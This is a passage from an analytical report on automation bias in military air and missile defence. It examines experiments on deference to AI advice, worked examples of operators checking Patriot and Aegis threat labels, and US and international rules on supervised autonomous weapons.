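The count must therefore include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If the advice was correct in half of the 516 rounds, the researchers recorded "aversion" in 229 of those 258 rounds because the cadet did not change the answer. Cadets who were as accurate as they had been in practice would already have had the right answer in about 200 of the 258, and keeping it did not mean rejecting the advice. They could have rejected correct advice in at most about 60 rounds.

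The error matters because the researchers conclude from it that whatever protected cadets from automation bias did not protect them from algorithm aversion. The published counts can't support that conclusion.

The automation-bias rates have a similar problem, but in the other direction. Someone whose first answer was wrong could not be misled by wrong advice that agreed with it, so the 18% and 8% understate how often people abandoned a correct answer when the AI contradicted it.

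### Whether it matters that the adviser is a computer

Automation bias should mean more than a general willingness to take advice. In the aircraft task, it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst. On the lower of the paper's two measures, cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with a human analyst, while civilians did so in 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither gap was statistically significant. Cadets sensibly paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. The civilians did not make this distinction.

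Other experiments have found that people do favour computers. Jovchevski and colleagues describe one by Klingbeil and others (2024), in which participants judged from a stranger's record whether the stranger would cooperate in a game. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% chose to cooperate without advice, and 44% did so when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

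When Dzindolet and others asked people to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would perform, most expected the aid to do much better. Participants later learned that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had, but being told why it might err still increased their trust in it. The explanation was presumably meant to help them judge when to rely on the aid, but it may instead have made the aid's errors seem excusable.

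These results may differ from those of the aircraft experiment because the tasks differ. A participant can compare a wing with a picture in the guide, but cannot check a prediction about a stranger, and may then rely on a belief that computers are good at predicting. A radar operator's task is somewhere in between, because the operator can check a track's speed and altitude but cannot see the aircraft.

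Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as finding that the most effective designs make people engage critically with an aid's output and verify it independently. They add that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

### When following the aid is rational

Critics of the concept object that following a usually accurate aid is sensible, even though it sometimes leads to an error. Suppose a person identifies 80% of aircraft correctly and an aid identifies 95%, that the only answers are "friend" and "enemy", and that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

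*aid right, person wrong: 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19*

*person right, aid wrong: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04*

When the person and the aid disagree, the aid is right 83% of the time (0.19 out of 0.23), so someone who always defers to it will make far fewer mistakes than someone who never does. But an experimenter who examined only the cases in which the aid was wrong would see the person who always defers give up correct answers repeatedly, and might call this bias.

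Deferring completely to automation can be the official procedure. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply that users trust a system too much when their trust exceeds what it can do, even if they are unsure of their own judgement. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but is not confident. An AI rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data contained too few people with such incomes, yet defers to it because it has usually been right. Low confidence does not excuse deferring, because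 the officer had a specific reason to distrust the AI in this case.

Jovchevski and colleagues partly judge trust by results alone when they classify the pathologists' 38 harmful changes as automation bias. The loan officer's example is convincing, but it doesn't justify this, because a good policy of deferring to an aid will also produce some harmful changes. Skitka's students are a clearer case of bias. They knew that the gauges were always right and the program was not, so no amount of confidence in the program could justify following it against a gauge. The civilians who were nearly guessing at aircraft are a much weaker case.

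For air defence, the average accuracy of an aid can also be a poor guide to its threat labels. The aid in the example above is right in 83% of all disagreements, whatever the mix of aircraft. Now suppose that only one aircraft in 100 is an enemy, and that the aid labels a particular track "enemy" while the operator thinks it is a friend:

*track is an enemy: 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.0019*

*track is a friend: 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0396*

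When few aircraft are enemies and the aid classifies a track as an enemy but the operator judges it friendly, the probability that it is an enemy is only about 5%. In most disagreements under these conditions, the operator suspects a friendly aircraft that the aid has correctly cleared. An operator could therefore be right to defer when the aid classifies a track as friendly and wrong to defer when it classifies one as an enemy. Operators would not learn this from experience of the aid's overall accuracy, and could easily learn the opposite.

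### Failing to look and looking without effect

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the aid without consulting evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person follows the aid despite having seen that evidence. They regard weak bias as a kind of negligence and strong bias as a surrender of judgment. Their main example of the strong form is the pathologists, who had already made their own estimates.

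People can fail to look at a contradictory reading, look at it without taking it in, or take it in and still trust the computer. All three produce the same wrong button press, so an experimenter needs to know at least where the person looked to tell them apart. A more prominent altitude display may help someone who never looked at the altitude, but not someone who read it and decided that the computer was more likely to be right.

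Both forms of automation bias require that the person had evidence they could realistically have used. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count an error as automation bias if an excessive workload or an impossible deadline prevented any check. On that definition, whether the term applies to the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 depends on whether they had about a minute to decide or less than ten seconds.

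An organisation can also make people defer to a system they don't especially trust. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, many doubted the reliability of software that predicts reoffending but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Kahn and colleagues likewise attribute the error to the organisation, rather than to the operator's bias, if people trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because they are following military procedures. Patriot crews before 2003 were trained to trust their system without question, so at least some of their apparent bias was obedience to that training.

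## What a human check can correct and how to improve it

A crew can improve on the software's accuracy only if it checks the threat labels rather than obeying every one. Its check is a second test, in which it will sometimes accept false labels and reject true ones. How much the check helps depends on how well the crew tells false labels from true ones and on whether it has evidence that the software lacked.

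### The operator as a second test

In the worked example for Iraq in 2003, an excellent classifier produced about 41 false missile labels and nine true ones. Suppose that an operator reviews all 50 and rejects 90% of the false labels, but also 10% of the true ones:

*wrong engagements = 41 × 0.10 ≈ 4*

*real missiles let through = 9 × 0.10 ≈ 1*

About two-thirds of the approved shots would then be at real missiles, although only 18% of the labels were correct. If the operator rejected only half the false labels, about 20 wrong engagements would remain, and 28% of the approved shots would be at real missiles.

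An operator's approval is evidence that a label is true, so it has a likelihood ratio. The careful operator approves 90% of true labels and 10% of false ones, a ratio of 9. The other operator approves 90% of true labels and 50% of false ones, a ratio of 1.8, which is lower than the 2.25 that Ralston assumed for a missing IFF reply.

The careful operator prevents about 37 wrong engagements but misses 0.9 of a missile. The check is worthwhile if a missed missile is less than about 41 times as bad as a wrongful shot. Bertuccelli's estimates would make it at least a few hundred times as bad, so the crew would do less harm by approving every engagement. Commanders who expect small conventional warheads would conclude from the same error rates that the check is worthwhile.

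These results also assume that the operator has time to review every label. If there is time for only 60% of them, the system fires at unreviewed targets in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

| Check by the careful operator | Wrong engagements | Real missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the system fires at everything it labels a missile | 41 | 0 |
| All labels reviewed | 4 | 1 |
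| 60% reviewed, automatic mode | 19 | 0.5 |
| 60% reviewed, semi-automatic mode | 2.5 | 4 |

After launch, a crew can still correct a mistake by aborting the interceptor. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), by the time commanders saw what the *Gettysburg* was doing in 2024, it was too late for a "Bittersweet" call to prevent the shootdown. Aborting is also risky if the target is a real threat, since there may be no time for another shot.

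### When the operator and the software share a fault

The careful operator's 90% depends on seeing something that contradicts the label. Suppose instead that interference creates a false track with a missile's speed and course. The screen then looks just as it would during a real attack, so the operator rejects such a track only as often as a real missile, 10% of the time. If *s* is the share of false labels that come from faults of this kind, the number of wrong engagements is:

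*41 × (0.9 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s))*

If none of the false labels come from a shared fault (*s* = 0), four wrong engagements remain, as before. If half do, about 20 remain, so the careful operator does no better than the one who rejected half the labels. If all do, 37 remain, so the check prevents only four wrong engagements and still loses about one real missile.

To solve this problem, the crew needs evidence that the fault has not affected. Taking extra care isn't enough, and neither is having a second person look at the same screen. The Tor operator in Tehran could have compared the display with the position of a known airliner. The officers who recognised the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 as false had sensor data that had not passed through NORAD's computers.

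The same test applies to larger teams. When the Army tried moving the firing decision from the battery's van to a battalion centre, Hawley wrote that the centre had to improve the crew's awareness enough to make decisions more accurate, and had to do so in time. Adding people who see the same data would meet neither condition.

### Boredom and lost skill

Operators get little practice at rejecting false alarms in real operations. About 60 Patriot units were in the region in 2003, so if each of the example's 50 labels had appeared at only one unit, the average crew would have seen less than one in a month.

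Hawley explains that automation gives operators less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch. Staying alert through long uneventful periods is hard mental work, and he considers it unrealistic to expect people to keep it up. When something goes wrong, people who have been monitoring are slower to notice it and to take over than people who were already in control. He reads General Vane's "one minute of panic" as the crew's scramble to work out what was going on.

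Operators' skills also fade with disuse, as they do among pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls. Simulator sessions can slow the loss, but the extreme situations that most need human intervention are the hardest to train for. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

His account is based on decades of work with Patriot and on research into automation, but it includes no measurements of how quickly a crew's attention declines. It therefore supports more practice without showing how much is needed or how long a watch should last.

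Hawley's models for a better organisation are nuclear submarines, air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier flight decks, where people stay wary and catch small errors early. The comparison is only partly useful because controllers and deck crews handle aircraft all day and see the results of their decisions, while a missile crew may wait weeks for a track that matters and never learn whether it judged other tracks correctly. Hawley also notes that such wariness is hard to sustain, and that several of these groups had to build a culture at odds with their parent organisation.

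### Compliance and reliance

False alarms and missed threats affect crews differently. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance means taking no action when it doesn't. Too much compliance leads crews to act on false alarms (commission errors), and too much reliance leads them to overlook threats the system has missed (omission errors). The students in Skitka's study were both too compliant and too reliant.

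Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, and they led the radar operators in the 1958 Canadian test and some Patriot soldiers in 2003 to lose faith in their equipment. Suppose an operator made suspicious by false tracks rejects 95% of false labels and 40% of true ones. This operator would approve only two of the 41 false labels but would let almost four of the nine missiles through. An inquiry that counted only friendly-fire incidents would rate this operator above the careful one.

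The effect on reliance is harder to predict. A system that raises an alarm at almost anything rarely misses a real threat, so a crew could reasonably relax when there is no alarm. But a crew that no longer trusts the system may start searching the raw radar picture, which takes time from other work, or may pay less attention to the screen altogether.

The review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that occasional visible errors keep people alert. Designers can put such errors into training, where a wrong label cannot kill anyone, rather than into a system in use.

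### Changing the labels

Narrower criteria reduce the number of false labels that reach the crew. In the earlier bell-curve example, a stricter threshold cut false alarms from 41 to one but raised the expected number of missed missiles from about 0.1 to 0.8. The careful operator does worse on both measures, with four wrong engagements and an expected 0.9 missed missiles. Combining the stricter threshold with the careful operator would reduce wrong engagements to 0.1 but miss about 1.6 of the nine missiles.

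A stricter threshold works even when the crew is tired. But it would miss more missiles in a mass raid, and unusual friendly aircraft could still trigger it. The narrower criteria that the British inquiry called for might have saved the Tornado, but software tuned to Iraq's known weapons could have missed a missile type that nobody knew Iraq had.

When a label remains uncertain, the display could list the measurements it is based on and how old each one is. This could have shown the crew that shot down the Tornado whether the software had already taken the missing IFF reply into account. On the *Gettysburg*, a time next to each IFF reply could have shown which replies were out of date.

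Reading the evidence takes seconds, and more information can crowd a display. An explanation can also increase misplaced trust, as it did in the experiment by Dzindolet and others. Displaying the speed or altitude is probably safer than displaying a sentence that justifies the label, because the operator can compare a number with how a missile or an airliner would fly.

An "unknown" label lets the software avoid choosing between a missile and an aircraft, but a crew can still choose wrongly. The *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook jets for missiles although its screens showed them as "unknown", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). This suggests that the crew, rather than the software, supplied the missile label. An "unknown" label therefore needs to come with an instruction, such as to call the carrier or check the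 flight schedule. If the crew must hold fire while it checks, any real missile among the unknowns gets closer.

Designers could also hide the software's label until the operator has made an independent judgement. The evidence that this helps is weak. The pathologists in Rosbach's study and the West Point cadets all answered before seeing the advice, and some still changed their answers to match wrong advice. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so neither can show whether answering first helped.

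Having one person assess a track before hearing anyone else's opinion would suit a slow track better than a ballistic missile, which leaves much less time for an extra step. The *Vincennes* tracked Iran Air 655 for about seven minutes, long enough for one person to assess its altitude and route independently. Patriot's separate switches for identification and engagement might allow this for aircraft, since an operator can already identify them manually.

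### Training crews to reject a wrong label

In Skitka's experiment, teaching people about automation errors cut commission errors by about a third but did not reduce omission errors. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Surprises are valuable, according to Hawley, because crews who master routines come to believe they are ready for combat, and the routines then confine them when something unexpected happens. He cites the term "experiosclerosis" for this.

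If every odd track in training turns out to be a friendly aircraft, the quickest way for crews to score well is to reject anything odd, and they would then miss a real missile with an unusual flight path. Instructors need to include such missiles and record both when crews accept a false alarm and when they reject a real threat. Hawley recommends building trust through experience, so that crews learn when the system is dependable and when to check it more closely.

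The main drawback of training is the time it takes. The Army would have to take crews off watch for classes and keep soldiers in the job longer to benefit from what they learn. Hawley's account of Patriot training suggests that the Army has been reluctant to do either.

### Matching the mode to the threat

Patriot crews currently engage aircraft and cruise missiles manually, while the system usually engages ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This gives people control where they have the most time to use it. However, it would not protect an aircraft misclassified as an anti-radiation missile, as the Tornado was, unless crews also reviewed apparent anti-radiation missiles manually. That review would put the crew and radar at some risk if the missile were real.

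Manual engagement could also let cruise missiles through in a large raid, because many simultaneous targets may overwhelm the crew. A crew could switch to automatic mode when a raid begins, but someone has to recognise the raid in time, and friendly aircraft may still be in the air.

The controls need to be clear. A separate "hold fire" control, instead of the launcher setting that commanders improvised in 2003, would add one action before each genuine shot. Requiring permission from a higher headquarters takes longer, often too long to intercept a ballistic missile.

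Safe corridors reduce the number of harmless aircraft that a battery has to judge. They help only if planners account for where the batteries are, which they did not do for the Tornado. Even a well-placed corridor stops friendly fighters from freely chasing an enemy through the missile zone, and a damaged aircraft may be unable to stay inside it. An enemy who learns the route could also follow it to look friendly.

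### IFF, shared tracks and the Navy's repairs

Newer IFF equipment should make friendly replies more reliable, but the replies still have to reach the operator. The War Zone lists a failure to display Mode 5 replies among the *Gettysburg*'s faults. Mode 5 is the encrypted successor to Mode 4, which performed so badly in 2003. Aircraft without the new equipment cannot reply in Mode 5, so crews need to know which allies still use Mode 4.

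Better IFF also makes an undetected failure more misleading, because a missing reply is stronger evidence of an enemy when friendly aircraft reply reliably. More reliable IFF therefore needs equally reliable fault reporting.

The watch that fired on the jets in 2024 had no such report. According to The War Zone, the crew had also not properly reported such failures up the chain of command. A warning on every console would show the fault even if no one remembered to mention it at the handover. With IFF down, though, the crew would have to identify aircraft some other way, such as by calling the carrier. If the call took a minute, a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second would come 15 km closer. False fault warnings would cause the same delay for no benefit, and crews might learn to ignore them.

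Sharing tracks can fill gaps in what a ship's own sensors detect. According to DOT&E, Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network on Navy ships and aircraft, builds a ship's tracks by combining its sensor data with data from other units. But a combined track helps with identification only if the friendly label stays attached to it, which did not always happen on the *Gettysburg*. Waiting for another unit's data also takes time, and a false track that spreads through the network can look like independent confirmation.

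Officials told The War Zone in December 2025 that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct faults in Aegis, and had started 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation. Fixing the software across the fleet made sense because the IFF fault was not confined to one cruiser, and more than 30 surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting.

The training initiatives fit U.S. Fleet Forces Command's finding that the cruiser and its strike group had too few chances to train together. More joint training before a cruiser takes charge of air defence would leave it less time for other duties, which is a serious drawback when the fleet has few ships to spare.

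The repairs would be better judged by how often a ship now loses a friendly aircraft's reply, how quickly the watch notices, and how many simulated friendly aircraft the ship still fires on. The officials who announced the repairs gave none of these figures, and the $55 million and 15 initiatives don't measure how well the repairs work.

### What recent tests have found

Recent public test results show continuing problems with the equipment that a human check depends on. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports reliability and stability concerns with both the Aegis display system and the SPY-1 radar. DOT&E found one recent version of Aegis "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and concerns about its availability. If a display freezes or a radar drops out, the crew can no longer check a label for itself.

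In March 2025 tests, USS *Chosin*, a cruiser of the *Gettysburg*'s class, worked with a destroyer to track targets over the shared network. The exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network, and mechanical and electrical trouble on the *Chosin* shortened the test. DOT&E did not publish the details and does not yet have enough data to judge the effectiveness of this series of Aegis versions. The Navy expects to finish the tests in fiscal year 2027.

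The Army is replacing Patriot's self-contained command posts with the Integrated Battle Command System, which networks radars and launchers so that a battery no longer has to depend on its own radar. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* urged the Army to finish correcting faults found in earlier tests and to demonstrate the corrections. It also reports that a test campaign in November 2023 could not be used to judge effectiveness because the simulation tools for a new radar were immature.

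Problems with the simulation tools delayed a dedicated follow-up test until June 2025. The program did not solve all of these problems, so DOT&E postponed its verdict until a retest in early 2026 (*FY 2025 Annual Report*, 2026). The same report describes frequent communication faults between the command system's operations centre and a new launcher during simulated missions in 2024. In that trial, the simulation also failed to produce an interceptor flight for most of the engagements that soldiers ordered, so effectiveness could be judged only from two live firings.

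*U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) describes a successful flight test by an air defence battalion on 2 October 2025. A successful firing shows that the network can support an engagement, but it shows little about how the crew would treat a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile, unless the test includes one.

According to DOT&E, the new radar for Patriot's interceptors will cover every direction. That should reduce missed threats from behind the battery, but it will also give crews more friendly aircraft to identify. The Army planned further operational tests of the radar for fiscal year 2026. DOT&E's annual report covers this radar and the new command system but has no separate entry for Patriot, so it does not show whether Patriot crews now make fewer of the errors seen in earlier software tests.

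Independent testing has also shrunk. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO found 90 of the 173 weapons programs on DOT&E's oversight list in May 2025 were removed after an order by Hegseth. The number overstates the loss, because the reasons for removal included programs being cancelled or merged as well as decisions that oversight was no longer necessary. GAO also found that the office now lacked expertise in important fields such as electronic warfare, which matters for false tracks caused by interference.

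Tests also need to treat the crew as part of the system. Hawley found that no test had ever verified the Army's assumption that Patriot operators would make up for known classification errors. Testers classed soldiers' performance as a support issue and relied heavily on questionnaires. DOT&E still says surveys are often the only way to assess workload, fatigue and frustration. That may be true of fatigue, but a survey cannot measure how many false labels an operator would approve, because operators do not know which errors they have missed.

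Testers can measure how often crews reject false labels by planting some among true ones and counting the crews' decisions, though precise results take many trials. If crews reject 45 of 50 planted labels, their true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. For the 41 false labels in the Iraq example, that range means between one and nine wrong engagements. The test also needs enough real threats to show how many the crews reject by mistake. It should include long quiet periods between alarms, because otherwise the crews will be more alert than on an ordinary watch.

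## Rules on human control of air and missile defence

The main American rule on weapons that fire without a person's approval is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. It allows Patriot and Aegis to fire automatically under supervision. It also requires realistic tests, but sets no limit on how often such weapons may fire at the wrong target. No international treaty covers autonomous weapons, and governments agreed only in November 2026 to start drafting rules.

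### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot in automatic mode fits this definition even when a crew is watching, and it counts as "operator-supervised" because the crew can step in and end an engagement.

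A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find, identify and rank potential targets. An operator who approves a wrong label in semi-automatic mode therefore counts as having selected the target, however briefly they looked at it.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A crew can therefore spend a minute on a lone aircraft and no time on each missile in a raid, but it is hard to show that any particular automation setting breaks the rule. Hawley similarly complained that the Army had not defined "positive human control".

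The military must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt, and test again after changes. Displays must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the system's status. These display rules were already in force in 2024, when the *Gettysburg*'s new watch did not know that its IFF was malfunctioning. The military must also watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that require more tests. In 2003, such a check might have revealed that Patriot's broad missile criteria were poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

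The directive's stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. It explicitly rejects minimising risk by never firing, which was the best choice in Ralston's calculation when sensors were poor and enemies rare. It gives no figure for "acceptable", so in the Iraq example an official could defend a classifier with 41 false labels or insist on one with a single false label.

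These duties apply to every program, but DOT&E evaluates only those on its oversight list. For the 90 programs removed after Hegseth's order, the service that wants the weapon has more say over whether the tests were good enough.

### The exemption for saturation attacks

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

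Supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they defend an occupied base or a crewed ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and select only "materiel targets" (equipment rather than people). They must still meet the testing requirements, and officials must record why the exemption applies.

The Department of Defense's 2023 version widened the exemption. The earlier text covered weapons defending crewed bases and weapons on board crewed platforms. The 2023 text adds networked defence, in which the weapon may be some distance from the place it protects, as launchers in the Army's new command system can be. It also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone specialist, told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot.

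The wording on targets also changed. The older text ruled out "selecting humans as targets", whereas the newer one refers to materiel. A fighter is materiel but carries a pilot, so the exemption could be read broadly to cover weapons meant to fire automatically at piloted aircraft, or narrowly to cover only missiles and drones.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists a provision that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days.

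The directive only determines which autonomous weapons need extra scrutiny, although Lawfare describes a widespread belief that it bans some of them. Critics consider the directive far too weak. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the 2023 text with Human Rights Watch, concluded that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop instead of controlling them.

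### The update ordered in 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, which could change any of the 2023 rules. The order, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), mainly aims to speed up AI adoption. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. It doesn't specify whether the Pentagon must keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or the exemption for saturation attacks.

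The order reopened an argument about how to define autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a separate weapon system. That could bring more scrutiny to systems in which software classifies the target and a person fires, such as Patriot in semi-automatic mode. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions instead.

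In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put some of the policy into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require a way for operators to stop an engagement, records of how the system selected its targets, and a central record of failures and near misses.

The records might be the most useful part for air defence, because investigators of Lieutenant White's death in 2003 had no recording. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, would judge whether the weapons worked as expected, although the Pentagon has asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

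The committee's draft has no legal force. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons against small drones, but it was not yet law on 8 December.

### International rules and automation bias

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. Under the declaration, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should train people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Training alone may not be enough, since it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment. A country could follow this provision and still have crews who overlook missiles that the software missed.

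A group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Their draft of May 2025 calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This goes beyond training, because detecting the bias would probably mean testing crews, for example by planting false labels among true ones. But the phrase "as much as possible" lets each country decide how much to do.

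On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

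The existing law of war is binding on the use of automatic weapons, as it is for any others. It requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military. This protects airliners, but the law offers little protection to friendly fighter aircraft because it deals mainly with the treatment of civilians and enemies.

| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover automatic air defence? |
|---|---|---|
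| Law of war | Binding on states | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can change it | Yes, usually without senior review |
| Political Declaration | None | Yes, if the software counts as AI |
| UN experts' 2025 draft | None | Depends on the final definition |
| Senate committee's 2026 draft | None unless enacted | Yes, if the weapon can select and engage targets by itself |

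The condition about AI matters because Patriot and Aegis run on hand-written rules, so a government could argue that their software is ordinary automation rather than AI. Crews can trust such software too much just as easily as they can trust AI too much.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments, and Russia joined neither statement.

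American law has a weaker provision. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Guidance that accompanied a 2024 presidential memorandum went further and barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from these decisions. Trump's June 2026 order rescinded the memorandum and its guidance, so the ban has lapsed unless later guidance restored it.

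The Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. A ban on automated launch decisions would not stop false warnings like those of 1979 and 1980 from appearing on screens. The 2022 statements also cover actions that inform the decision.

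These commitments would not apply to Golden Dome's planned orbital interceptors unless the interceptors carried nuclear warheads. A mistaken automatic launch at a Russian or Chinese space rocket could therefore cause a nuclear crisis without breaking any rule on human control of nuclear weapons.

### The dispute over supervised fire

Defenders of automatic fire argue that people cannot approve every shot in a saturation attack, and Bertuccelli's timings support them. An article in War on the Rocks adds that the phrase "human in the loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. It argues that people exercise judgement when they authorise force, before anyone deploys the weapon. For Patriot, that would mean choosing the operating mode, the protected area and the rules for identifying targets.

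Critics can reply that the people making those choices don't know which transponder will fail or when a false track will appear. The commanders in Iraq also relied on broad missile criteria that others had written. The case for automatic fire is therefore strong during a heavy raid but much weaker when a battery stays in automatic mode for weeks in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

ARI's April 2026 report, *Hands on the Trigger*, argues that supervision under pressure turns into "rubber-stamping". It cites a 2021 study by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who found that decades of automated air defence had made a minimal human role seem normal. The Army's training of Patriot crews before 2003 supports this, and people's limited ability to stay alert makes the problem worse.

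ARI's examples are less convincing. It presents White's death as a case of a human approving the machine's decision, but the tactical director didn't knowingly approve a shot. ARI also relies on the shortest of the conflicting estimates of how long the Tornado crew had. The best reply to ARI is that supervision sometimes works, as it did at Alpha Battery in 2003.

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It cites research, including a study of drivers taking over from automated cars, finding that people need about three seconds to gain a minimal grasp of a situation and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. Yet ARI argues that operators with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation. By that reasoning, human control would also be nominal with a five-second window,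 which ARI accepts is only a bare minimum.

A five-second delay would lose an interception only if fewer than five seconds remained before the last useful moment to launch, although a Scud flying at 1,680 metres a second covers 8.4 km in that time. In any case, ARI would exempt time-critical defensive systems, probably including Patriot when it fires at ballistic missiles. The override time in Patriot's 1987 software could already provide such a delay.

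ARI also proposes certifying AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" listing gaps in its training data, the conditions in which it has been tested, its known failures and the uses for which it is unsuitable. The best argument for certification is that crews cannot fix a bad design during an engagement, yet the Army left Patriot crews to cope with known classification errors. A buyer also has more influence before paying. Certification could also cover weapons that are exempt from senior review.

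The main objection to certification before a contract is delay, which leaves troops without a defence they may need. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a Pentagon effort to reform its historically lengthy approval process for anti-drone weapons. Certification before a contract also assumes that the software is nearly finished, and later updates could make the certificate obsolete. Certifying a classifier would not have supplied the missing radios to the battery that shot down the Tornado, or corrected the Tor unit's misalignment in Tehran. Certification is probably most useful for learned classifiers, because a buyer can test them on unfamiliar targets.

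### One battery in automatic mode

Suppose an American Patriot battery is defending an occupied air base in automatic mode, with the override time set to five seconds. A friendly fighter with a dead transponder descends towards the base, and the software labels it an anti-radiation missile. The interceptor launches after five seconds and takes another 35 seconds to reach the fighter, so the crew has 40 seconds to stop the engagement. The crew sees only the label and the missing IFF reply, and does not intervene.

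Shooting down the fighter could comply with the directive if the battery's tests, displays and training also met the requirements. The battery is meant to intercept missiles attacking an occupied base, so it needs no senior review, and mistaking a fighter for a missile doesn't change its intended use. The crew could have aborted the interceptor, so the weapon was supervised.

Much depends on whether the battery should have been in automatic mode. Commanders may not use a weapon outside the exemption without specific approval, but the directive doesn't define a "time-critical" attack or specify how long a battery may stay in automatic mode between raids. Automatic mode would be easy to justify during a raid. Even after three quiet weeks, though, a commander could argue that any missile attack would be time-critical, which would allow the battery to stay in automatic mode indefinitely.

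It is equally unclear whether 40 seconds allows an "appropriate" level of judgement. It might be plenty for a crew with a data link to a surveillance aircraft that had followed the fighter home. But a crew with no other source of information could be unable to tell the fighter from a missile even with the full 30-second override time. A minimum decision time such as ARI's does not measure what the crew can find out in that time.

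The directive also doesn't divide responsibility among the commander who chose automatic mode, the operator who did not abort, and the officials who accepted such broad missile criteria years earlier. It requires "appropriate care" from everyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon, which could include the commander and the operator. If the battery belonged to an ally that had bought it from the United States, the directive would have governed the approval of the sale but not how the ally's crew used the weapon.
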